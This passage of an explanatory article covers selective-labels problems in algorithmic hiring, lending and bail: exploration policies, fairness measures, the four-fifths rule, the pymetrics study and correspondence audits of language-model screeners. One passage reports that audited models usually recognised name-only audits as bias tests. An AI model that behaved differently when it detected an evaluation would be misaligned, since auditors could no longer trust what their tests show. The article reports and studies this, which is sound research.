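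The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden promise, the strict ones' interviewees should have been hired more often. They weren't, which supports the weighting. Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored in the top half and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

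Together, the checks are good evidence that both models predicted hires better than the recruiters did. The size of the improvement is less certain because the estimate comes only from the weighting.

Li and colleagues also saw no sign that either model learned anything useful in the 16 months they analysed, and the difference in hiring rates between the two models over time was too noisy to be statistically significant. The real data therefore show that exploring did little harm, but not that it helped. To look for benefits, the researchers simulated one group's applicants improving steadily through 2018 until every one of them would be hired. When the improving group was Black applicants, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which had been selecting very few of them for interviews. In simulations where a minority group got weaker, the exploring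 model selected far fewer of its members.

One larger limit is that "quality" here means being hired by this company, so if its interviewers were biased, a model could score well by predicting their bias. Another is that Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants from the training period. Among the workers with ratings, those the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores correlated positively but mostly weakly with ratings.

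The other limit is that the models ran on old records. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. It would learn more slowly than a model used in live hiring, and if the five were the best of the 50, it would overrate the other 45. Li and colleagues found no reports of a company using such a model to hire.

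Some evidence from real employers suggests that exploring can have lasting effects, though no algorithm was involved. Li and colleagues cite the economist Conrad Miller, who found that temporary affirmative action policies led to lasting gains in minority representation. We would expect this if employers had been underestimating minority workers and the policies gave them a chance to discover their mistake.

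### Why a fixed cut-off can get stuck

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that retraining alone may never correct a cut-off that starts too high. Many training methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on the recorded outcomes. If everyone above the cut-off succeeds, there are no mistakes, so the model keeps rejecting good applicants below the cut-off.

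Their lending example shows that the problem can also arise when the records contain mistakes. A new bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It first lends only to people above a cautious cut-off on a credit score that runs from 300 to 820, then fits a logistic regression to their repayment records to decide who gets future loans. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the fitted model's decisions were essentially useless, and collecting more data from the same borrowers would not have helped. A lower starting cut-off did much better, but any fixed cut-off still leaves some people with no chance of a loan.

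The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, which Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy. This creates overlap by design. Because the selector sets the chances, it knows them exactly and can use them as weights. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data collected this way are enough, in principle, to find the best policy. The selector could do this without random numbers, for instance by accepting every hundredth applicant below the cut-off.

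Accepting everyone with a 50% chance would also work, but it would be extremely wasteful. A more practical version, the semi-logistic policy, accepts everyone above the cut-off. Below it, an applicant whose score is s (a negative number) has a chance of

1 / (1 + exp(−s))

This is 27% for a score of −1, 5% for −3 and 0.7% for −5, so most of the exploration happens near the cut-off.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating release as the equivalent of acceptance. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had produced more total benefit, even counting their losses from exploration. The exploring policies also had smaller gaps between the release rates of white defendants and others.

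Neither example has a fixed number of places. A college that guaranteed admission to everyone above its cut-off might have no places left for exploration. Even a small chance of admission for each applicant below the cut-off can use many places when most applicants are below it. Virginia Tech has about 50,000 more applicants than seats, so giving each applicant below the cut-off a 1% chance would use about 500 of its 7,000 places.

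### Why the bar should start low

How long an employer should keep exploring depends on how many decisions it has left. Suppose a group's success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 20%, and hiring ten people would be enough to tell which. The employer's usual hires succeed half the time. The group's expected rate is 45%, so a model without an exploration bonus would reject everyone in it. Hiring ten people from the group would produce an average of 4.5 successes, compared with 5 from the usual hires. But if the group's rate turns out to be 70%, each later place filled from it adds 0.2 expected successes. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the average gain is 0.1 per later place, and exploring is worthwhile if the employer has more than five further places to fill.

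Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for applicants who all look alike on paper. Let p be the current estimate of their success rate and c the rate at which accepting someone just breaks even. A success earns 1 − c and a failure costs c. Rejecting someone earns nothing and reveals nothing. The value of accepting the next applicant is

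p − c + γ × [p × V(after a success) + (1 − p) × V(after a failure)]

V is the value of choosing as well as possible from then on, and γ, a number below 1, makes later results count for less. V can't be negative, because the selector can always stop accepting people. The part in brackets can therefore make accepting someone worthwhile even when p is below c.

Wei proves that the selector should accept people as long as p is above a bar, and that the bar starts low and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. If c is 40% and γ is 0.95, the bar is at most 35% after ten outcomes and at most 39.5% after 100. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants who differ. The selector keeps a separate bar for each kind of applicant, unless there are too many kinds, in which case a statistical model estimates the success rate and how much evidence there is for it.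 In experiments, these policies consistently did better than the alternatives when there were few kinds of applicants.

This policy needs no randomness, but it doesn't completely prevent wrongful exclusion. Once p falls below the bar, the selector permanently stops accepting applicants from the group, sometimes only because the ones it accepted happened to do badly. Stopping can still be the right decision for a selector that gives later applicants less weight than present ones, because the expected benefit of learning more is too small to justify accepting more of the group now. Wei finds that every group should always keep some chance of acceptance only if later applicants count as much as present ones. A college with a public duty to future applicants might reasonably weigh them equally, but an employer with one vacancy a year has much less to gain from learning about a group.

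### The price in the colleges example

In the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar colleges, a model predicted that 80% of the 450 rejected applicants from unfamiliar colleges would succeed, but only 24% would have.

Suppose the employer had hired 40 of those 450 at random instead of 40 of the familiar applicants, who succeed 60% of the time. About 10 of the 40 would have succeeded instead of 24, reducing the year's successes from 160 to about 146. In return, the employer could have estimated the rejected group's success rate to within about 13 percentage points, using a 95% confidence interval.

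That is easily precise enough to show that the 80% figure is wrong, and this matters because letting the model fill all the jobs would have led to about 85 fewer successes. Here exploration helps the employer by showing that it should not hire more people from a group. This argument for exploration is less familiar but just as good.

| People hired to explore | Successes given up | Margin of error |
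|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 19 points |
| 40 | 14 | 13 points |
| 160 | 57 | 7 points |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people hired, so hiring four times as many people costs four times as much but only halves the margin. Twenty people would probably have been enough to reveal this mistake. An employer should therefore decide in advance how large an error it needs to detect and hire only as many people as that requires.

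One employer's exploration can also benefit others, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to explore. Komiyama and Noda analyse a subsidy that pays firms to follow the upper-confidence-bound rule. In their model, the total subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of hiring decisions, so 100 times as many decisions would need only about ten times the money. A cheaper version of the subsidy ends once firms have some data on the minority group, because the natural variety among applicants then lets firms keep learning without it.

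Applicants may be safer when employers use different models, since someone rejected by one may be accepted by another. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single model shared by every employer could also explore a lot if it used a rule like the upper confidence bound. How much variety helps also depends on whether employers share their results. If they don't, an employer that rejected an applicant won't learn that the applicant did well elsewhere, so its model won't be corrected.

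### Who bears the cost

Exploration puts some applicants in an experiment they didn't ask to join. Those accepted get a chance they would not otherwise have had, but they can still be harmed. In the colleges example, about 30 of the 40 would fail. A student who drops out may be left with debt, and somebody who gives up a secure job for one they then lose would have been better off if rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues reject full randomisation, noting that in bail it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, and they call for research on how to explore ethically.

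Selectors already take chances on people they know little about, usually without recording what they learn, which partly answers the objection to accepting applicants in order to learn about them. But an employer that reserves some places for exploration should still tell applicants so and support the people it accepts this way. Exploring at the interview stage avoids most of the harm, since a failed interview takes up only an afternoon of an applicant's time.

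Exploration can also be unfair to the applicants who lose their places. At the company Li and colleagues studied, the exploring model would have cut the Asian share of interviewees from 57% to 43%, which means about 320 fewer Asian applicants among the 2,275 interviewed. Some of them were probably stronger candidates than the people who replaced them. Komiyama and Noda raise the same concern about the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. In their model, the rule gives minority workers a chance to correct employers' underestimates, but it can also unfairly keep skilled majority workers from getting a job. This harm is smaller if the rule is temporary.

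However, every other method displaces somebody too. The supervised model would have cut Black and Hispanic applicants' interviews by more than half. Exploration is unusual because a rejected applicant may have had a better predicted chance of success than the one accepted, which is hard to explain to the person rejected. Wei also describes a "sequence unfairness" in the rising bar, because early applicants get the benefit of the doubt and later ones with identical files don't.

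Exploration can also create legal risk. The main models in *Hiring as Exploration* used race, ethnicity and gender to make predictions and to set the exploration bonus, so an applicant could score higher for belonging to a rarer group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating applicants differently this way is legally contested. When they removed those features, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the exploring model's interview selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

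Removing race also raised the Asian share of interviewees from 43% to 63% and lowered the white share from 33% to 23%. Many applicants were Asian, so including race had lowered Asian applicants' bonuses. Without race in the model, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. An employer that removes protected features therefore still needs to check which applicants its bonus favours.

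Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which required the supervised model to choose interviewees from each racial and ethnic group in proportion to its share of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute this to rigid timing, because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong each group's applicants were in that batch. But more than 80% of those selected were still white or Asian. If they had been as good as the supervised model's usual choices, the overall rate would have been at least 26%, so reserving places for Black and Hispanic applicants can't explain most of the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence against quotas in general, and a college that admits a whole class at once would not have the same timing problem.

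For colleges, the hardest practical problem may be delay. An employer learns the result of an interview within weeks, but a college may wait up to six years for a graduation rate, and by then its applicants and courses may have changed. It can use first-year grades instead, but they are a weaker proxy target. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes simulating new applicants and using them to update the admission policy and the model of outcomes. Each applicant then gets their own probability of selection. This could help a college plan under uncertainty, but the college can't learn from simulated applicants how a group it has never admitted would do.

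### Interviews and lotteries

Collecting more information before deciding is often the least expensive way to learn more about an uncertain applicant. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats selection as a series of stages, from reading résumés to phone interviews to visits, each more informative and more expensive than the last. Its algorithms decide whom to examine further. In simulations with data from a large US graduate programme in computer science, the algorithms made better choices than the existing process or used less of the budget. A programme learns more about its current applicants this way, but to find out whether the interviews themselves predict success, it still needs outcomes for people who interviewed badly.

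A lottery among applicants with nearly equal predictions can supply some of those outcomes with little loss. Suppose a college with 1,000 places admits its top 900 applicants outright and draws the last 100 at random from the next 300. If those 300 have predicted chances of graduating spread evenly between 58% and 62%, the 100 with the highest predictions would produce about 61 graduates and a random 100 would produce about 60, a loss of roughly one graduate. Differences that small are often well within the model's error, so the actual loss may be even smaller.

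Each of the 300 applicants in the lottery has a one-in-three chance of admission, so the college knows how to weight their outcomes. If it can also track the 200 who lose, it can estimate the gain from being admitted, Y(1) − Y(0), which it can't do from ordinary records. With one year's lottery, it could estimate the average gain in graduation rate to within about 12 percentage points, and with five years of lotteries, to within about 5 points.

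Another argument for lotteries doesn't depend on learning about applicants. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that when several people have a claim to something that can't be shared, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. A strict ranking for 1,000 places gives no chance to the applicant ranked 1,001st, even if the difference in scores is meaningless. Some New York City high schools already use similar lotteries.

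However, a college that holds a lottery only among near-tied applicants learns only about those applicants. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proposes a way to learn about lower-scoring applicants too. The selector accepts everyone above the cut-off and accepts people in a band below it with a set probability. It then recalculates both the cut-off and the lower edge of the band from each new batch of outcomes. A follow-up, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), explains how a cautious selector can raise the lower edge to accept fewer unqualified people.

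Even a moving band may never reach applicants with very low model scores. A selector would have to set aside a few places for them, as in the colleges example, and accept that most of the people it chose might fail.

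## Can anyone tell whether a screening model is fair?

To judge whether a screening model is fair, an auditor has to choose what to compare between groups. Some comparisons need only a list of who applied and who was accepted. Others depend on how the rejected applicants would have done, which the selector's records don't include.

### Three measures of the same decisions

The employer in the colleges example hired 250 of its 1,000 applicants. In the table below, an able applicant is one who would succeed if hired. The two kinds of college could stand for any two groups, such as men and women.

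| Measure | Familiar colleges | Unfamiliar colleges | Whose outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | Nobody's |
| Success rate among hires | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | The hires' |
| Share of able applicants hired | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 150 (27%) | Everybody's |

Applicants from unfamiliar colleges were only a quarter as likely to get a job as those from familiar ones, but this gap makes the bias against them look more severe than it is, because a smaller share of them were able. An employer who knew in advance which applicants were able, and hired all of them and no one else, would still accept 60% of applicants from familiar colleges and 30% of those from unfamiliar ones.

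Applicants from unfamiliar colleges who were hired succeeded more often, which suggests that they had to meet a higher standard. They did, since the employer asked only them for a work sample. But success rates can also differ when the standard is the same. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of success. If the people hired have a 55% chance in one group and a 90% chance in the other, the success rates will be 35 points apart.

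The share of able applicants hired is probably closest to what most people mean by a fair chance. When this share is the same for every group, computer scientists call it equality of opportunity. Able applicants from unfamiliar colleges were two-thirds as likely to be hired as those from familiar ones, which also suggests bias against unfamiliar colleges, but much less than the selection rates do.

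Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, note that a model that is fair by one definition will generally be unfair by at least one other. An employer and its critics can therefore disagree about whether a model is fair even when both have calculated correctly.

The employer could not have filled in the last row of the table. It knows that 120 of its hires from familiar colleges and 40 from unfamiliar ones succeeded, but the totals of 300 and 150 able applicants include people it rejected. In the example, 110 of the 450 rejected applicants from unfamiliar colleges would have succeeded, but the employer's records would be the same if the number were 60 or 10. If it were 60, the employer would have hired 40 of 100 able applicants, or 40%, the same as for familiar colleges. If it were 10, the employer would have hired 40 of 50, or 80%, and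 the bias would seem to run the other way.

Calculating the measure from the hires alone doesn't help, because every able person among them was hired, so the result is 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap in this measure is always zero among accepted people, however unfair the decisions were.

Hiring some applicants at random could supply the missing number, but measuring fairness takes many such hires. After the 40 random hires described in the previous section, the employer could estimate only that it had originally hired between 19% and 44% of able applicants from unfamiliar colleges, so it could not rule out equal treatment. With 160 random hires, the range would narrow to between 22% and 34%.

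### Predicting the missing outcomes

An easier approach is to predict how the rejected applicants would have done and treat the predictions as their outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses this approach to look for fairer models that are about as accurate as an existing one.

The method works because many models can be almost equally accurate overall and still treat groups very differently. An auditor sets a tolerance, such as an average loss no more than 1% above the existing model's, then searches for the models within it that have the largest and smallest gaps between groups. If a model with a much smaller gap is just as accurate as the existing one, the existing model's owner can hardly claim that accuracy requires the larger gap.

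Coston and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They searched among simple models that used only age and the number of earlier offences. Among the models within the 1% tolerance, the gap between Black and white defendants' average predicted risk ranged from −6 to 12 percentage points. The gap for COMPAS was 19 points. But every model within the tolerance still gave Black defendants who did not reoffend higher average scores than white defendants who did not. Some unfairness of that kind may be impossible to remove without losing accuracy.

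The COMPAS test left out defendants who stayed in jail, for whom there were no data. In a second test, Coston and colleagues used 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank and simulated both the lending decisions and the defaults, so they knew every applicant's outcome. For every method they tried, testing models only on people who got loans made the gaps between richer and poorer regions look smaller than they were. Predicting the missing outcomes gave models with smaller gaps and no loss of accuracy.

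This approach requires overlap, and it requires that no relevant information went unrecorded. Without the work samples, the model in the colleges example predicts that 360 of the 450 rejected applicants from unfamiliar colleges (80%) would succeed. The employer then appears to have hired 40 of 400 able applicants, or 10%, when the true share is 27%. The 10% estimate equals the selection rate because the model expects rejected applicants to do as well as hires, so the model adds nothing to a comparison of selection rates.

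*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for this kind of error. It is simplest for the gap between two groups in the share of applicants who are able:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × ε₁ − r₀ × ε₀)

For each group, r is the share of applicants rejected and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overrate those rejected applicants. For unfamiliar colleges, r is 0.9 and ε is about 56 points, so the error raises the group's measured ability rate by about 50 points. For familiar colleges, the error is zero. The true gap is −30 points, since 30% of applicants from unfamiliar colleges and 60% from familiar colleges are able. Adding the 50-point error gives a measured gap of +20 points, which makes the weaker group look stronger.

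A model trained to shrink the measured gap could learn to exploit these errors and leave the true gap unchanged. The remedy in the same paper discourages the model from rejecting people who are very unlike anyone accepted so far, so that some outcomes are still observed for every kind of applicant. In simulated lending, three fairness methods that looked only at accepted borrowers left gaps of 30 to 41 points in the share of able borrowers who got loans. A method that ignored fairness left a gap of 38 points, so the three helped little or not at all. The new method cut the gap to 3 points, though the lender earned less. It did less well in a simulation of admission to a preparatory course for Brazil's national school exam. The aim was to bring the shares of each group able to pass the exam within 5 points of each other, but the best result was a gap of 12 points.

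### Borrowing from lenient judges

Arnold and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random and some release 85% or more of defendants. They don't need to assume that the records contain everything the judges used to decide. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial.

If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among the people released would be the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They used the same method to estimate how misconduct relates to race and to each of the model's inputs.

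With those figures they could compare Black and white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. An ordinary model, trained on released defendants, gave the Black defendants risk scores that were 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 8%. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, this gap is

Γ₁ × β₁ + Γ₂ × β₂ + … + Γₖ × βₖ

where β is the weight on an input and Γ is the difference between the groups in that input, among people with the same outcome. Suppose, in hiring, that equally able applicants from one group have half an internship fewer on average, and the model adds four points per internship. That input alone lowers the group's scores by two points.

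The remedy is to remove Γ from each input before training. Here the developer would add half an internship to the record of everyone in the disadvantaged group. For the bail model, the full procedure removed the gap and cut the average squared error by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits came from different steps. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the gap. Removing the gap then reduced accuracy very slightly.

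*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that a model recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total gap in the model's recommendations, so the total gap was a reasonable guide to unequal treatment in this setting. But nobody could have known that without first estimating the missing outcomes.

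The method works less well when selectors are strict. In the section on testing, one recruiter hired 30% of applicants, of whom 65% succeeded, and the other hired 50%, of whom 60% succeeded. If the success rate keeps falling in a straight line as more applicants are hired, it will be 47.5% when everyone is hired. If further hires instead succeed as often as the lenient recruiter's extra hires did, 52.5% of the time, the overall rate will be about 56%. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the data don't show which is right. Extrapolating from a selector who accepts 85% of applicants takes much less guesswork, but a very selective college would be guessing about nearly all of its applicants. The adjustment also uses each person's race explicitly, which may be unlawful.

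### A test that needs no guesses

Liu and colleagues offer a test that assumes nothing about how the selector chose people. It applies when fairness means equal selection rates and accuracy means the share of decisions that match the outcome.

The test fills in each missing outcome with the current model's prediction, so the current model makes no mistakes on those people. If an alternative model still makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes really are.

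Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, with 50 from each of two equally large groups. Recruiters working without a model hired 80 of them, of whom 60 succeeded and 20 failed, with the same results in each group. The current model would reject all 100 applicants, including the 60 who succeeded, so it makes at least 60 mistakes. The alternative would accept all 100. It makes 20 mistakes on the people the recruiters hired and at most 20 on the others, so it makes fewer mistakes than the current model.

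Now suppose the recruiters had hired only 40 of the 100, of whom 30 succeeded. The current model makes 30 known mistakes, while the alternative could make as many as 70, so the test is inconclusive, as it probably will be for most selective employers and colleges. The test also requires some recorded successes and failures for every kind of applicant. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the test to real data, but a positive result would be very hard to dispute.

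### The four-fifths rule

US practice relies on selection rates, which can be compared without any of these methods. A group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is markedly lower than that of the group with the highest rate. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, under which the ratio of the two rates must not fall below 0.8. In the colleges example, the ratio is 10% / 40%, or 0.25.

Auditors normally also check that the difference is too large to be chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together, they calculate

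z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

and look for a value of at least 1.96. Suppose an employer accepts 30 of 50 men and 22 of 50 women. The ratio is 0.73, but z is only 1.6, so the result could be luck. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be about 5. A small employer can therefore have a large gap that no test confirms.

### Four million applications to one vendor

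*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deployed screening models, applied this rule to pymetrics, the assessment company. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or block the research.

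Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, on average 58% of those who apply to a position. Bommasani and colleagues could not see the employers' final decisions, so they treated the other applicants as rejected. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand.

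In the combined data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 0.90 times the highest, well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

But combining positions can hide large gaps. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who gave their race.

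| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 17.6% of positions without the correction. After correction, 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. The true totals may well be higher, because only 40% of applicants gave their race and many positions had too few of these applicants to test.

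The games contain no obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. This evidently didn't always work, possibly because the applicants for a particular job differ from the people pymetrics checked the model on.

Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the models were unfair in the other senses. Bommasani and colleagues had more access than any other outside researchers have had, but they had no data on how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They therefore couldn't calculate what share of able applicants the models recommended, or tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

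### Rejected everywhere

The records also show how the same person fared with different employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If ten models each rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, and their decisions were independent, all ten would reject only about one person in 6,000. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the researchers' more careful test also found far more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

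Some of this happened because different employers shared 42 of the models. An applicant who failed with one employer was bound to fail with another that used the same model, but few people applied to two such positions. A more common cause is probably that pymetrics stores each person's results for 330 days and reuses them, so poor results on the games can count against someone at every client during that time.

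Bommasani and colleagues argue that ordinary hiring doesn't work like this. They reanalysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that about as many applicants were rejected by every company as independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment used equally appealing applications, so there were no weak applicants for every company to turn down. Some real applicants are weaker than others, and careful employers would reject many of the same ones even without software. The pymetrics data show that the same people often fail repeatedly, but not how many of them should have passed.

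Applying more widely reduces the risk of being rejected everywhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

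### What a shared model does to missed talent

When many employers rely on the same or similar models, researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every field has the same plant.

Suppose an able applicant applies to five employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about one time in 3,000. If they share a model, all five will reject her one time in five. Using different models also helps employers discover mistakes, because if one of them hires her and she does well, her performance contradicts the others' predictions.

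*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* questions whether this argument works for hiring. A person can't take jobs at several firms at once, so if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people get hired in each round whether or not firms share a model. The same number of outcomes are therefore observed. For example, five employers with ten jobs each can't all hire the top ten people in a shared ranking, so together they have to go down to the fiftieth.

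That is a good reply to the claim that a monoculture tries out fewer people, but it is less convincing about which people get tried. Someone the shared model always ranks sixtieth will never get one of the 50 jobs, whereas five different rankings would probably place her in the top 50 sometimes. The reply also depends on employers working down a list. The pymetrics models used a fixed cut-off, so an applicant below it got no recommendation even if jobs stayed empty. Recruiters who sometimes ignore the model make it less likely that the same people are always rejected.

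Firms rarely publish their employees' evaluations, so a vendor that collected them from all its clients could have an advantage. If one client hired someone the model had underrated and that person did well, the vendor could use the result to correct the model for every client. But pymetrics trained its models on existing employees, so an applicant's later success elsewhere would not have changed them in this way.

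Employers that buy from different vendors can still make similar decisions if the underlying language models favor the same applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open-weight models from different developers. They compared each model's base version, which has learned only to predict text, with its post-trained version, which the developer has taught to follow instructions. They had the models choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied the race, gender and age of one applicant.

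They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Post-training raised this rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications, since their choices now followed the match between applicant and job more closely. The exclusion rate is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. Even ten models that judged perfectly would exclude about half of these applicants, because only one applicant in each pair can be chosen.

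The differences between groups are better evidence of a problem, because the groups had the same qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Bone and colleagues signalled age by changing only the graduation year on a profile, so part of the effect could be a penalty for years that the work history didn't explain. But real résumés usually reveal age in the same way.

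### Testing language models with matched résumés

Bone and colleagues' experiment is a kind of correspondence audit, which submits applications that differ only in signs of group membership. Economists have long used such audits on human employers. These audits don't require outcome data, because two applicants with otherwise identical files should get the same answer, whatever it is.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. In each pair, one profile had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

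A pair shows a preference only when the model chooses just one of the two applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in the experiment with 108 human employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results could be chance, because the researchers tested so many models.

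The results for gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear preference.

The direction of bias therefore seems to have changed, but the evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. Bone and colleagues' data support this only weakly. Post-training shifted models towards Black applicants on average, but two of the ten models accounted for nearly all of the shift.

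Other audits have produced conflicting results, even for models of similar age. This may be because the results depend on how the auditor asks the model to judge applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

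The reversal did not appear. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. The gap between Black and white names in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as their names did. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race was 0.049, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

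The models also usually identified audits that changed only the applicant's name. When they ranked four copies of one profile under names that suggested different races, they declared a tie every time. They described the request as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time when asked afterwards what it was for. But the ties don't prove that the models were suppressing a racial preference, because identical files gave them nothing to rank by. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The useful evidence came from sets that varied both race and applicant quality. The models described these as fairness tests, without being asked about fairness, only 2% of the time.

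Vohra and Ravikiran nearly concluded, wrongly, that rewording the instructions lowered Black applicants' ratings by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The Black and white names in that subset of the data were attached to different applications, and the effect vanished when they compared ratings of the same applications. They caution against treating their results as proof that a model is fair, because they used only 12 basic profiles in each field and names are a weak signal of race compared with everything else in a real application.

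### Passing is not the same as working

Equal treatment of names in a correspondence audit is not evidence of validity, because the audit doesn't measure whether the people chosen do well. A screener that chose people at random would pass a large enough audit. In the colleges example, hiring 250 people at random would select 25% of each group and 25% of the able applicants in each. About 112 of the 250 hires would succeed, compared with 160 under the employer's own method.

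Passing a correspondence audit also doesn't rule out other kinds of unfairness. Both résumés in a pair list the same college, so a screener that rejected everyone from unfamiliar colleges would pass. The audit measures only the effect of the name because all the other inputs are identical. Real applicants differ in those inputs, and the differences can produce adverse impact even when the name has no effect.

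A valid screener can also fail a fairness test. The employer who could see the future would have a ratio of 0.5, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. An auditor who saw only the selection rates could not tell that employer from a prejudiced one without evidence that the scores predict performance in that particular job. Neither the pymetrics records nor any of these language-model audits contain such evidence. A vendor could satisfy the four-fifths rule in every position even with games that have nothing to do with the work.

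## Who answers for a screening model, and what can they be made to show?

In the earlier example, a recruiter read only the top 50 of 500 ranked files. Suppose a vendor built the software, the employer chose to use it, and the recruiter rejected the other 450 applicants without opening their files. If one of those applicants complains, the vendor, the employer and the recruiter can each plausibly blame one of the others. A college that writes its own program, as St George's and the University of Texas did, has no outside vendor to blame.

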